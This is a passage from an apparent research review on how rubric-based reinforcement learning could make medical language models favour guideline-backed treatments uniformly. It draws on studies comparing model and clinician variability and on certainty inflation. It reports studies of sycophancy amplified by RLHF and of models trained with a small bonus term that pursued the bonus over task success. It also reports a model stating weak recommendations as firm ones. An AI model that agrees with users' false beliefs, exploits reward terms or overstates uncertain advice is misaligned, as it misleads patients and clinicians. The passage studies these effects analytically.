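Xiao, Li and colleagues had already described this outcome for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). They called its extreme form preference collapse. In RLHF, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. In their example, 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A reward model that represents this split accurately gives the majority's answer a slightly higher reward, but maximising that reward without a penalty produces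 the majority's answer every time.

In one respect, a rubric is worse than a reward model trained on human preferences, because its points don't reflect the size of the majority. Under the standard model of human preferences, the reward gap grows with the majority. A 51–49 split gives a gap of 0.04, and a 90–10 split gives 2.2. A narrow majority therefore creates only weak pressure, and even a modest KL penalty can contain it. In a rubric, the criterion "recommends drug A first" is worth the same 5 points whether the guideline panel was unanimous or split ten to nine.

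### A general result from research on sycophancy

The same reasoning applies to any behaviour that a reward favours, intentionally or not. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version while studying sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's false belief. A behaviour becomes more common when it appears disproportionately often among the base model's high-reward answers. For a behaviour that an answer either shows or does not, the change is

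$$q - p = p(1-p)\,\frac{m_1 - m_0}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers that show the behaviour, $m_0$ is the average over answers that do not, and *Z* is the average over all answers. Readers who consult the original should note that its β is the inverse of the one used here. A β of 0.1 in this section is a β of 10 in theirs, and a larger value there means stronger optimisation.

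The factor *p*(1 − *p*) measures how divided the base model is. It is 0.25 for an even split, 0.24 for the 60–40 split and about 0.05 when 95% of answers agree. Under weak optimisation, the change is roughly *p*(1 − *p*)*d*/β, so answers shift most on questions where the base model is most evenly divided. In the drug A example at β = 0.5, this approximation gives a rise of 12 percentage points, close to the exact 11. Under strong optimisation, the denominator *Z* also matters, and less common options gain the most. At β = 0.1, an option with a base share of 60% gains 35 percentage points, while one with a base share of 30% gains 54.

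When optimisation is weak, the direction of the change depends only on which group of answers has the higher average reward. Strong optimisation can reverse the direction if the group with the lower average has a few answers with extremely high rewards. This is less likely with rubric scores because they cannot exceed 1.

Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction using public reward models. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. They then used best-of-N selection, which samples N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and less common on the others.

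Best-of-N selection would have a similar effect on the drug A example without any training. If the other criteria are equal, a system that samples four answers and keeps the best one recommends drug B only when all four answers do, which happens 2.6% of the time, so drug A's share rises from 60% to 97%.

The theorem holds for any bounded measure of an answer, so the proof also works with "recommends drug A" in place of "agrees with the user". Applying it to guideline bias is still an inference, because Shapira and colleagues studied learned reward models rather than rubrics and did not measure whether rubrics from conflicted guidelines produce a reward gap. They also assume exact optimisation, which real training only approximates. In their account, optimisation amplifies a bias that the reward already contains. With a guideline-derived rubric, that bias would come from the criterion and,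 ultimately, from the panel that wrote the guideline.

Rubrics can also stop a bias from reaching the model. In an experiment in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers injected gender bias into the preference labels used to build rewards. As they increased the bias, the share of gender-stereotyped job recommendations rose substantially with conventional neural reward models but changed little with rubric-based rewards. The rubric could be used to detect that a model treated comparable people differently, but not which gender benefited, so the reward could hardly convey the bias. A criterion that names drug A lacks this protection because it specifies which option should benefit.

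### How GRPO moves the share

GRPO approaches the ideal through many small updates. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models these updates for rewards of 0 or 1 without a KL penalty, a setup that closely fits a compiled guideline. Its equations resemble those for natural selection, with reward in place of fitness. In this model, the share of answers with drug A cannot settle between 0 and 100%. If those answers keep earning more reward, their share eventually rises to 100%, although the last stretch is slow. By the paper's formula, the move from 95% to 99% takes about one and a half times as long as the move from 60% to 95%.

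This happens even if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge correctly passes 90% of the answers that recommend drug A and wrongly passes 20% of those that recommend drug B. Answers with drug A still get higher rewards on average, so their share tends towards 100%, but more slowly. Rad and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a small model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when the checker was better than chance and fell when it was worse than chance.

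The usual form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain that for right-or-wrong rewards this number measures how much the sampled answers disagree. In the earlier sample of 10 answers with drug A and 6 with drug B, dividing by it cancels out the criterion's weight. The scores relative to the group become +0.77 and −1.29 with the criterion worth 5 points, and they would be the same if it were worth 1 point, even though the rewards would then be 1.00 and 0.94.

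Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, demonstrated this cancellation by training language models to carry out multi-step household tasks in a text simulation, with a large reward for success and a small bonus for predicting the next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed mainly in the bonus, and the division scaled this difference up to full size. Wang tried bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The bonus had about the same effect on the updates each time, and all three models ended up pursuing predictable observations, with success rates of 1% or less. Removing only the division restored performance to the level reached without the bonus.

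The effect depends on the small term causing most of the differences within the group. Medical rubrics have many criteria, and answers usually differ on several at once. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) notes that areas with many heavily weighted criteria then dominate the update, so a lightly weighted criterion continues to have little influence. The table below applies this to the drug A rubric, assuming a base share of 60%. In one case, answers meet each of the other four criteria half the time, independently. In the other, every answer meets all four.

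| Weight of "recommends drug A first" | Reward gap | Gap after division, other criteria vary | Gap after division, other criteria always met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.25 | 1.10 | 2.04 |
| 1 point | 0.06 | 0.26 | 2.04 |

A criterion worth few points could therefore gain influence as training proceeds. Early on, answers differ in whether they check kidney function, name urgent symptoms or propose a follow-up date. A model can learn to do all of these every time, and the choice of drug may then be the only difference left between answers. Even a 1-point criterion would then influence training as much as a heavily weighted one. This prediction follows from the arithmetic, but no one seems to have tested it on medical rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that the total by which the score is divided also cancels, so adding criteria that every answer meets would not help.

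Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out where GRPO comes to rest when it uses both the division and a KL penalty. For two-valued rewards, the resting point satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\right)$$

This is the earlier formula with the reward gap *d* replaced by $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is at least 2 and grows as the answers become more uniform. If only the drug criterion varies, its weight no longer matters. At β = 2, a strong penalty, the original formula raises drug A from 60% to 63%, while this one raises it to about 87%. At β = 0.5, the original gives 71% and this one gives practically 100%. Mroueh proved that the resting point is above the base rate unless the base rate is 0 or 1.

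Some developers use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which omits the division and so keeps the criterion's weight. The share can still go to 100% if there is no KL penalty. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a 9-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice prompts with one of four letters, worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. After 500 training steps with these plain rewards, no KL penalty and no division, the model put all its probability on the letter worth 1. The setting is artificial, but the reward has the same form as a rubric that prefers one of several acceptable options.

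Gao and colleagues also tested a reward meant to preserve variety. They used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions on which people's opinions differ, and rewarded the model for reproducing the human distribution of answers. With two sampled answers per question, GRPO instead converged on the majority's answer, and the squared error relative to the human distribution rose from 0.20 in the untrained model to 0.49. This failure is specific to rewards that depend on the whole group of sampled answers, because subtracting the group's average then cancels the credit for being different. An ordinary rubric scores each answer on its own, so the result is only an analogy. Still, it suggests that a developer who wants varied advice can't simply add a reward for variety and assume GRPO will produce it.

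### When the share does not rise

If the rubric doesn't score the choice of drug, the reward gap may be zero. The ideal model then keeps the base model's odds, though real training can still drift towards one of two equally rewarded answers. But the other criteria can also create a gap. Suppose a developer deletes "recommends drug A first" and keeps the other four criteria, including the 3 points for explaining the main side effects of the suggested drug. The model may explain drug A's side effects better, perhaps because its training text covers that drug more thoroughly. If 90% of its answers with drug A meet the side-effects criterion and only 50% of those with drug B do, the share recommending drug A rises from 60% to 71% at β = 0.1, although no criterion mentions either drug.

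Other criteria can also favour the alternative. If drug B is cheaper and the original rubric gains a 7-point criterion for choosing the cheaper of two suitable drugs, the rewards become 20/27 for drug A and 22/27 for drug B. At β = 0.1, drug A's share falls from 60% to 42%. The shift depends on the sum of all the criteria that distinguish the options, so an auditor who examines only one criterion may get the direction wrong.

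If the base model already recommends drug A in 98% of its answers, training can add at most 2 points. Its advice may still be biased, for instance because it learned from text that repeats the guideline, but reinforcement learning would not be the main cause. If the base model never recommends drug A, the reward will not make it start, because GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model samples. Mroueh observed this in mathematics, where success rates hardly moved on problems that the base model never solved. If the base model recommends drug A in 1% of its answers, only about one in 13 groups of eight answers contains the recommendation, and even the ideal model at β = 0.1 recommends the drug in only 11% of its answers.

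Training may also end well before it reaches the theoretical limit. In Mroueh's experiment, a small model trained on school mathematics problems at β = 0.1 improved its average success rate from 21% to 37.5% in one pass through the data. In theory, the rate should settle near 100% for every problem that the model sometimes solves. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors. A treatment preference might shift faster, because recommending a different drug requires no new skill, unlike solving a harder problem, but this is a guess.

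GRPO also slows down as answers become uniform. According to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), a group in which every answer has the same score provides no learning signal, even if that score is high. If 95% of answers recommend drug A, about two-thirds of groups of eight will be unanimous about the drug and provide no signal about that choice. Medical training runs are also often short. Most of those in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* stopped after 150 to 200 steps, when the reward and answer length had stabilised, and Lyu and colleagues' runs levelled off even sooner. The choice of drug may still be changing when the overall reward is stable, because one criterion contributes only part of the total.

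Stopping training early reduces the shift but doesn't change its direction, because the training target is still biased. Xiao and colleagues make this objection to early stopping as a remedy for preference collapse.

### Learning the criterion or going beyond it

The criterion's author may want the trained model to give a recommendation more often than the base model does. Suppose a panel strongly recommends vitamin K for a patient on warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull. If the base model gives this advice in 60% of its answers and the trained model gives it in 99%, the trained model has learned the recommendation faithfully and training has corrected a fault in the base model. Near-unanimity can be faithful to the criterion even when the recommendation is mistaken. A model trained in 2006 to aim for a haemoglobin level of 11 to 13 would have spread the panel's error by following the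 criterion as written.

Training can make a model favor a weakly recommended treatment more strongly than the guideline panel intended. Suppose a panel weakly recommended drug A, expecting about 75% of patients to choose it after a proper discussion. A model that puts drug A first in 95% of its answers favors the drug more than the panel did, even though it satisfies the criterion nearly every time. The criterion cannot convey the 75% figure because the judge scores one answer at a time, and each answer either puts drug A first or does not.

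The criterion's weight can't reliably convey it either. With a base share of 60% and without GRPO's division, reaching a share of 75% at β = 0.1 requires a reward gap of 0.069. The criterion would have to be worth about 1.1 points instead of 5, with the other criteria still worth 15. With the same weight, a question with a base share of 30% would end at 46%. Halving β would take the original question to 86%. A physician who assigns points to criteria is judging how important each one is, and usually knows neither the base model's shares nor the training settings.

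The panel's expectation that 75% of these patients would take drug A may be too high. If a fair reading of the evidence would put half of them on the drug, the panel's figure is biased by 25 percentage points, and even perfectly calibrated training would reproduce that bias. If the trained model instead recommends drug A for 95% of patients, training has added another 20 points beyond what the panel expected. A reviewer who checks the model's answers against the guideline would find 95% agreement and could take this as evidence that the training worked.

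## Do language models vary less than clinicians?

In theory, training against a rubric can make a model give almost the same advice every time, but the advice may be fairly uniform already. Several groups have compared existing models with doctors, or asked a model the same medical question many times. Their studies measure how much models vary, but they provide only indirect evidence about rubric training, because developers have not disclosed which rewards they used to train most of these models.

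Recent models usually give the same recommendation when asked the same question again, whereas doctors often disagree with one another. This makes models look far more uniform, but it compares one model with many doctors, and a single doctor might be just as consistent.

### One respondent and many

Suppose that 100 doctors treat equal numbers of patients with the condition in the drug A example. Sixty doctors always choose drug A and 40 always choose drug B. The decision entropy is 0 bits for each doctor's choices but 0.97 bits across all the patients. The table compares these doctors with three arrangements of language models.

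| Who gives the advice | Entropy when the same respondent answers again | Entropy across all patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 doctors, of whom 60 always choose drug A and 40 always choose drug B | 0 | 0.97 |
| One model that always chooses drug A | 0 | 0 |
| Ten equally popular models, of which six always choose drug A and four always choose drug B | 0 | 0.97 |
| One model that chooses drug A at random 60% of the time | 0.97 | 0.97 |

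Real doctors may be close to the first row, since training, habit and the practice of colleagues all tend to lead a doctor to the same choice each time. Distinguishing the second row from the third requires comparing several models, because asking one model repeatedly cannot separate them. The last row shows that variation isn't valuable in itself. A model that picks at random varies as much as the doctors do, but its patients receive drug B whether or not it suits them.

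### Fifty dilemmas

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compares models and physicians on the same cases. Its benchmark, VALUEPRISM, has 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations that serve different values. In one case, the choice is whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. Two physicians reviewed each of the 110 candidate cases, the second without seeing the first one's verdict, and the team rejected 60.

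Twelve models answered each case ten times, and twenty-five American physicians answered each case once. The team set the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to 1.0 so that it did not alter the models' probabilities.

For 11 of the 12 models, median decision entropy was zero, so each gave the same answer all ten times in at least half the cases. The median for the physician panel was 0.855 bits, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option.

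The models' answers did not vary more on cases where the physicians disagreed. The correlation between a model's entropy and the panel's averaged −0.005 and never exceeded 0.29. A user who asked the same question several times would therefore learn little about whether doctors disagree. The models' written explanations, however, mentioned an average of 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides equally, before recommending one option.

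Chandak and colleagues tested whether the wording of the cases or the instructions had produced this consistency. The models changed 3% of their decisions when they answered the original cases again, fewer than 9% when the team reworded the value-laden sentences, and 23% when the team reversed the ethical content. When the team removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one option.

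Ten answers per case are too few to measure strong concentration precisely. A model that picks one option 95% of the time will give ten identical answers in about 60% of trials, which makes its measured entropy zero. VALUEPRISM therefore cannot reliably separate a 95% share from a 99% one. It also cannot show how consistent a single physician is, because nobody answered twice. The cases concern conflicts of values, and answers may vary differently when the choice is between two drugs under a guideline.

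On one measure, the models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. Chandak and colleagues used each respondent's choices to estimate the relative weight that respondent gave to the patient's autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm, and justice. The average distance between these sets of weights was 0.0998 among models and 0.1135 among physicians. The interval for the difference runs from −0.064 to 0.040, so one group may still vary appreciably more than the other.

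### What happens to the minority's choice

A study of diabetes drug choices comes closer to the decisions that guidelines govern. Flory, Ancker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model GPT-4 Compared to Endocrinologist Responses on Initial Choice*, gave GPT-4 and 31 endocrinologists hypothetical cases with no single right answer and asked whether to start with metformin or another drug. The endocrinologists chose metformin in 31% of responses (95% confidence interval 23% to 39%), and GPT-4 chose it in 12% (7.9% to 17%). For patients with a history of gastrointestinal distress, the endocrinologists chose it in 21% of responses and GPT-4 in 2.9%.

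A minority of the specialists chose metformin, and GPT-4 chose it even less often. Concentration on the majority option would produce this pattern, but the study tested a finished model and so cannot show which stage of training, if any, caused the difference. Metformin is also an old, cheap drug, while many of its competitors are under patent, so GPT-4's answers leaned in a direction that would benefit manufacturers. Caution would explain the difference equally well, since metformin often upsets the stomach and doctors limit its use in patients with failing kidneys.

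GPT-4's answers varied little on repeated runs except for patients with intermediate kidney function, where the case for metformin is presumably least clear. Unlike in VALUEPRISM, the model's answers seem to have varied in cases where a doctor's might too.

Instructions also changed the result. Metformin's share rose to 25% when Flory and colleagues encouraged its use in the prompt. In *The Large Language Model GPT-4 Compared to Guidelines on Thyroid Nodule Management*, Flory, Petrov and Tuttle (2025) later tested GPT-4 on 100 hypothetical patients with thyroid nodules. GPT-4 recommended a biopsy for 67% when told to follow one American guideline and for 33% when told to minimise unnecessary biopsies. A hospital or company that writes a model's standing instructions can therefore shift the model's advice for every user without further training.

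Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, tried to reproduce the responses of a group of 137 physicians surveyed in 2017. The physicians had rated how likely they were to discuss various preventive services with two patients, on a scale from 1 to 5. Avnat and colleagues created 137 simulated physicians with a similar mix of age, sex, experience and type of practice, and had seven models answer the survey in each role.

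The models' ratings varied much less than physicians' ratings. Their median standard deviation was between 0.40 and 0.55, depending on the patient and the length of the visit, compared with 0.77 to 1.39 for physicians. When physicians mostly agreed (at least three-quarters or at most a quarter gave a service high priority), the models matched them in 94% of comparisons. When physicians were more divided, the models reproduced the division only 21% of the time. In short visits, 38% of physicians gave high priority to lifestyle advice such as diet and exercise, but only 8.8% of the simulated physicians did.

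The design probably exaggerates the difference. Age, sex and type of practice explain only some of the differences among doctors, so a model could play each role well and still produce too little variety. Every simulated physician was also prompted to follow the guidelines and standards of May 2017, and that instruction may have made the answers more alike. Several models chose services that offered more years of life per choice than the physicians' selections did, so uniformity did not always mean worse priorities.

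### When a model contradicts itself

Older models were less consistent. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) gave six models four short hospital cases, five times each, in spring 2025. The cases required judgement about whether to transfuse a heart-failure patient whose haemoglobin was just below the usual threshold, whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer, whether to discharge a patient whose kidney test result had slightly worsened, and whether to give a substitute blood thinner around a procedure.

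The lowest consistency was 60%, or three matching answers out of five, which is the minimum possible with two options. Of the 24 combinations of model and case, 12 produced five identical answers, 6 split four to one and 6 split three to two. In a post for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the researchers wrote that they had expected different models to give different answers, as six clinicians probably would. They were more surprised that the same model often gave different answers to the same case.

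OpenEvidence, the only specialised medical model among the six, gave the most concrete answers and never changed its recommendation. That consistency fits the idea that medical specialisation makes advice more uniform, but results from one product can't establish it. Landon and colleagues also did not investigate how the model's training differed beyond its use of biomedical literature.

More recent models were more consistent, even on real cases. In *Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) used the records of 67 patients with unruptured brain aneurysms, which can be treated or observed. Each of the three models gave the same recommendation all five times in 81% to 84% of cases. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) asked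 five models about 60 ethical dilemmas three times each. Depending on the model, all three answers agreed in 85% to 100% of cases, though the team had set the temperature to 0, which suppresses most random variation.

These results may differ from Landon and colleagues' because the models are newer, but the cases are also different. Landon and colleagues used cases that were only a few sentences long and left much unstated, so a model could fill in the gaps differently each time. VALUEPRISM's cases rule out obvious third options and state the patient's wishes.

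Smaller groups are more likely to be unanimous, so comparing rates of unanimity needs care when groups differ in size. In *Widely Available Large Language Models Are Not a Reliable Source*, a study of treatment after a first shoulder dislocation, ChatGPT gave two users the same answer in 70% of 40 cases, while six physicians were unanimous in only 15%. If every answer independently had an 80% chance of favouring the first of two treatments, two answers would match 68% of the time and six only 26%, although the underlying variation would be the same.

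A model that gives the same answer to identical text can still treat similar patients differently. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared 226,191 model responses with 7,356 annotations by physicians on whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit or needed medical resources. Changing a patient's gender or tone without changing the clinical situation altered the models' recommendations more than the physicians'. In this respect models vary more than clinicians, but the extra variation comes from irrelevant details and doesn't correct a biased recommendation.

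### One model in place of many doctors

Different models often give different advice. In each of Landon and colleagues' four cases, at least one of the six models disagreed with the rest, and in two cases they split three to three. In Narayan and colleagues' study, at least one of the three models diverged on 19% of patients. ChatGPT and Gemini recommended treatment more often than the hospital's specialist team, while Claude showed no significant tendency either way. However, in all ten cases where every model favoured treatment and the team chose observation, the team had relevant information that the models' case summaries lacked.

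Language models can vary as much as doctors do. *Large Language Models' Clinical Decision-Making on When to Perform a Kidney Biopsy* (Toal, 2025) reports how eight models, tested in 2024, answered a questionnaire that 1,181 kidney specialists had already completed. Between 32% and 67% of the specialists chose the most popular answer to each question. One model was as unlikely to recommend a biopsy as the most cautious 1% of specialists, and another was more likely to recommend one than 99% of them. Toal asked each model only once, so some of the variation between models may be due to chance.

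A patient who consults one model is not exposed to this variety. In the example of the 100 doctors, 60% of patients receive drug A. If half of the patients follow a single model that always recommends drug A, the share rises to 80% and the decision entropy across patients falls from 0.97 to 0.72 bits. The model is no more consistent than any of the doctors it replaces, but some of those doctors would have chosen drug B.

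Chandak and colleagues call this a deployment monoculture. Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range of most individual physicians, so each resembled one doctor with strong views. The other four gave patient autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. A health system that adopted one of those four would apply that model's priorities to all its patients, even if another health system's model had quite different ones.

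A market with many models would preserve more variety only if patients used different ones and the models' errors were independent. Models trained on the same public rubrics may make correlated errors.

### Where training narrows a model's answers

Language models lose variety during post-training, the stages that turn a model trained on general text into an assistant. In an early study, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) found that models wrote overwhelmingly positive reviews even of books that had divided human reviewers. Varying the prompts and sampling settings did not restore the range of opinion. Wu and colleagues suspected that alignment training was the cause but did not isolate the stage responsible.

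In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could measure diversity after each training stage because the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, released its intermediate versions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version is trained to reason at length before answering, while the Instruct version answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), then direct preference optimisation, or DPO (learning from pairs of better and worse answers), and finally reinforcement learning. A third version, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the original model. The changes below are percentages of the original model's diversity.

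| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity came before reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues link Think's large early drop to its training examples, which came from just two other models. On questions about contested values, Think lost 78% of its diversity.

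These figures are evidence against the assumption that reinforcement learning is always the main cause of uniformity, but they do not contradict the calculation for drug A and drug B. The rewards in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning mostly checked for answers that could be verified as correct, and many of the 15 tasks, such as story writing, had no matching reward. The effect could be large where the reward did apply. On school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone removed 37% of the original diversity from Instruct. A compiled guideline uses a similar right-or-wrong reward.

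The measure also differs from decision entropy. Sixteen answers that each explain drug A differently could score high on diversity of meaning even though they all recommend it. Two answers could also be nearly identical but recommend different drugs.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured models' positions directly. They used everyday questions on which people with different cultural values would reasonably disagree, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. For each of six value dimensions, they trained two copies of a model, one to favour each side. They used supervised fine-tuning on three models, DPO on one of them and RLHF on another.

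All three methods made the favoured side dominant, even when the base model had leaned the other way. Under supervised fine-tuning, models chose it on nearly all test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Training used only multiple-choice questions, but the shift carried over to answers in the models' own words and to subjects left out of training. More training or weaker regularisation made it harder to get the opposite view on request. Often the model could no longer identify which answer expressed that view.

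For a weak recommendation, this loss would matter as much as the change in the default. A patient might say that their main concern is avoiding a side effect of drug A, and a model trained heavily towards recommending drug A might be less able to adapt. This extrapolates from cultural values to medicine, and from training on preferred answers to training on rubrics.

Studies of rubric rewards have looked at other outcomes. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that entropy fell early in training, then rose and settled at a higher level, whereas under ordinary RLHF it typically keeps falling. This is evidence against a general collapse in variety, but entropy here measures uncertainty about the model's next words, not about its recommendations. The paper also describes the trained model as more willing to take subjective stances instead of hedging, so its wording could become more varied while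 its positions became firmer. *RISE-RL* (2026) describes preserving variety as an unsolved problem in rubric training, and its method increased diversity in creative writing by 5.8%.

In medicine, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports answer quality before and after rubric training. On a part of HealthBench based on physicians' consensus, one form of rubric training lowered a small model's score from 54.1 to 26.0 and a larger model's from 62.5 to 29.5. Rubric training can evidently change medical answers a great deal, but none of these studies measured whether it also makes treatment choices more uniform.

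### The missing experiment

We lack a measurement of a model's treatment choices before and after rubric training, on questions where clinicians disagree and the guideline panel has financial conflicts of interest. The experiment would need questions with two defensible treatments and a weak guideline recommendation for one of them. Some recommendations should come from panels with financial ties to the maker of the recommended product, and others from independent panels. The two sets should be matched for medical field and certainty of evidence. A group of clinicians would answer every question twice, several weeks apart, to show how much they differ from one another and how consistent each one is.

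The researchers would then train copies of one base model with the same questions, settings and rubrics, changing only the criterion about the choice of treatment:

| Copy | Criterion about the treatment |
|---|---|
| Guideline | Rewards the option that the guideline recommends |
| Reversed | Rewards the other option |
| Neutral | None; the rest of the rubric stays the same |

The neutral copy is needed because the remaining criteria can favour a drug without naming it. If the neutral copy moves as far towards drug A as the guideline copy does, the treatment criterion is not responsible. The reversed copy, modelled on Dierking and colleagues' training towards both sides, shows whether the model follows the criterion or what it had already learned about the drugs. If the model follows the guideline criterion but resists the reversed one, the base model's earlier training offers some protection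 against bad criteria.

At regular points in training, each copy would answer every question about 100 times. If the true share recommending an option were 95%, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points, small enough to detect most changes that ten answers would miss. The main results would be the share of answers recommending each option and the decision entropy, measured before and after training and reported alongside the clinicians' figures. The test should include questions left out of training, reworded questions, and patients who state a preference for the other treatment. Repeating the runs with different KL penalties, criterion weights and versions of GRPO would test the predictions about optimisation.

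The reward contains no information about who paid the panel, so conflicted and independent recommendations should become more uniform at about the same rate if the base shares are similar. The direction of the change could differ. To test this, researchers would compare how far the model's advice moved towards sponsors' products with how far it moved towards comparable products that independent panels recommended.

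Even a large shift towards sponsors' products would not prove that the advice had become worse. Some questions would therefore need a later trial to compare the advice against, as with the haemoglobin targets. The base model's training text would have to end before that trial, because it might otherwise include the result.

Training a further copy of the model with stance-distribution matching could test whether uniformity is avoidable. In this method, proposed by Dierking and colleagues, a judge classifies the position each answer takes, and training moves the model towards a prescribed mix of positions. A developer could set the target at 75% for drug A, the share that the panel in the earlier example expected. A developer cannot set such a target with an ordinary criterion. In Dierking and colleagues' own tests, the method moved a model closer to its target on one value dimension while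 improving its reward on another.

The basic experiment looks affordable. It could start from the settings that Gunjal and colleagues published for a small model, so the main extra work would be choosing the recommendations, checking panel members' financial ties and recruiting clinicians. The idea that rubric training amplifies conflicted advice would lose much of its support if the guideline copy's shares stayed close to the neutral copy's even after long training with a weak KL penalty.

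## Do models state guideline advice more firmly than the guideline does?

Certainty inflation means stating a recommendation more firmly than its strength or evidence supports. A model can do this while keeping the guideline's choice of treatment. For example, a panel might suggest considering drug A, and the model might write that the patient should take it. A reviewer who checks only the choice of drug would miss the change. Advice gets its authority partly from firm wording and partly from deference, meaning how readily readers act on it, including when it is wrong. Researchers have measured both, but only in finished models and tools. Nobody appears to have measured either one before and after rubric training, so the link to rubrics is an inference.

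### Fifty-nine endoscopy statements

Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) tested wording most directly in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*. They extracted all 59 statements from four European endoscopy guidelines on bowel cancer and polyps, along with the recommendation strength and evidence quality that the panels had assigned. They wrote a short patient case for each statement and, in December 2025, asked GPT-5.2 for the most appropriate management under current guidelines. Three specialists then judged, yes or no, whether each answer's content agreed with the guideline and whether its wording suited the strength and the evidence, with the majority deciding. An answer failed on wording if, for example, it used "should" or "must" for a weak recommendation.

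| Guideline statements | Number | Content matched | Wording matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59 | 54 (91.5%) | 44 (74.6%) |
| Strong recommendation | 44 | 40 (90.9%) | 38 (86.4%) |
| Weak recommendation | 15 | 14 (93.3%) | 5 (33.3%) |
| High or moderate quality of evidence | 41 | 38 (92.7%) | 37 (90.2%) |
| Low quality of evidence | 18 | 16 (88.9%) | 8 (44.4%) |

GPT-5.2 agreed with the guideline on 14 of the 15 weak recommendations but worded only 5 of them suitably. The published wording counts add up to 43 when grouped by strength and 45 when grouped by evidence, instead of 44, but correcting one or two answers would not close gaps this wide.

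For comparison, consider a model that always writes "should", whatever the strength of the recommendation. If the specialists judged wording by strength alone, it would pass on all 44 strong recommendations and fail on all 15 weak ones, or 74.6% overall. GPT-5.2 had the same total. It passed on some weak recommendations by softening them, but failed on the same number of strong ones.

Maida and colleagues resubmitted every case with an added instruction to consider the strength of each recommendation and the evidence for it, and to calibrate the wording to them. The number of suitably worded answers rose from 44 to 56. Agreement on content rose from 54 to 57, which could be chance. Only three answers were still worded unsuitably, so GPT-5.2 must have worded at least 41 of the 44 strong recommendations suitably and cannot have improved by hedging everything. It was evidently able to moderate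 its wording but usually didn't unless instructed to.

The study tested one model and collected one answer per case, so a repeat might give somewhat different counts. It included only 15 weak recommendations. The specialists knew each statement's grade when they judged the wording, and one of them had helped write the cases. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), but a shared expectation that the model would overstate weak recommendations could also produce agreement. Because a single score covered both strength and evidence, the results cannot show which the model handled worse.

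Other models may not respond to such a prompt as well. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open models to grade the evidence behind clinical claims on a four-level scale, and their answers were no better than chance. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations did 25 to 27 percentage points better, though it relied largely on the vocabulary of the claims. The test was hard because about 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, which the study ranked against one another, and the models could hardly have learned that ranking in training. The endoscopy grades, by contrast, appear in published guidelines that may have been in GPT-5.2's training data. A prompt for calibrated wording may therefore work less well for guidelines that appear little in a model's training data.

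### Recommendations where the panel made none

A model can also overstate a guideline by answering a question that the panel left open. In *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair*, Śmietański, Zamkowski and Tyszka (2026) gave GPT-5.1 the 52 clinical papers behind a 2017 European guideline on hernias beside a stoma, a surgical opening in the abdomen. They told it to apply GRADE to nine clinical questions, allowed it to answer "no recommendation", and compared its recommendations with the panel's.

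The two agreed fully or almost fully on six of the nine questions, mostly where the evidence was better. The differences were mainly on questions with very low-quality evidence:

| Question | Human panel | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observe hernias that cause few symptoms? | No recommendation | Weak recommendation for observation |
| Keyhole or open surgery? | No recommendation | Weak recommendation to consider keyhole surgery in suitable patients |
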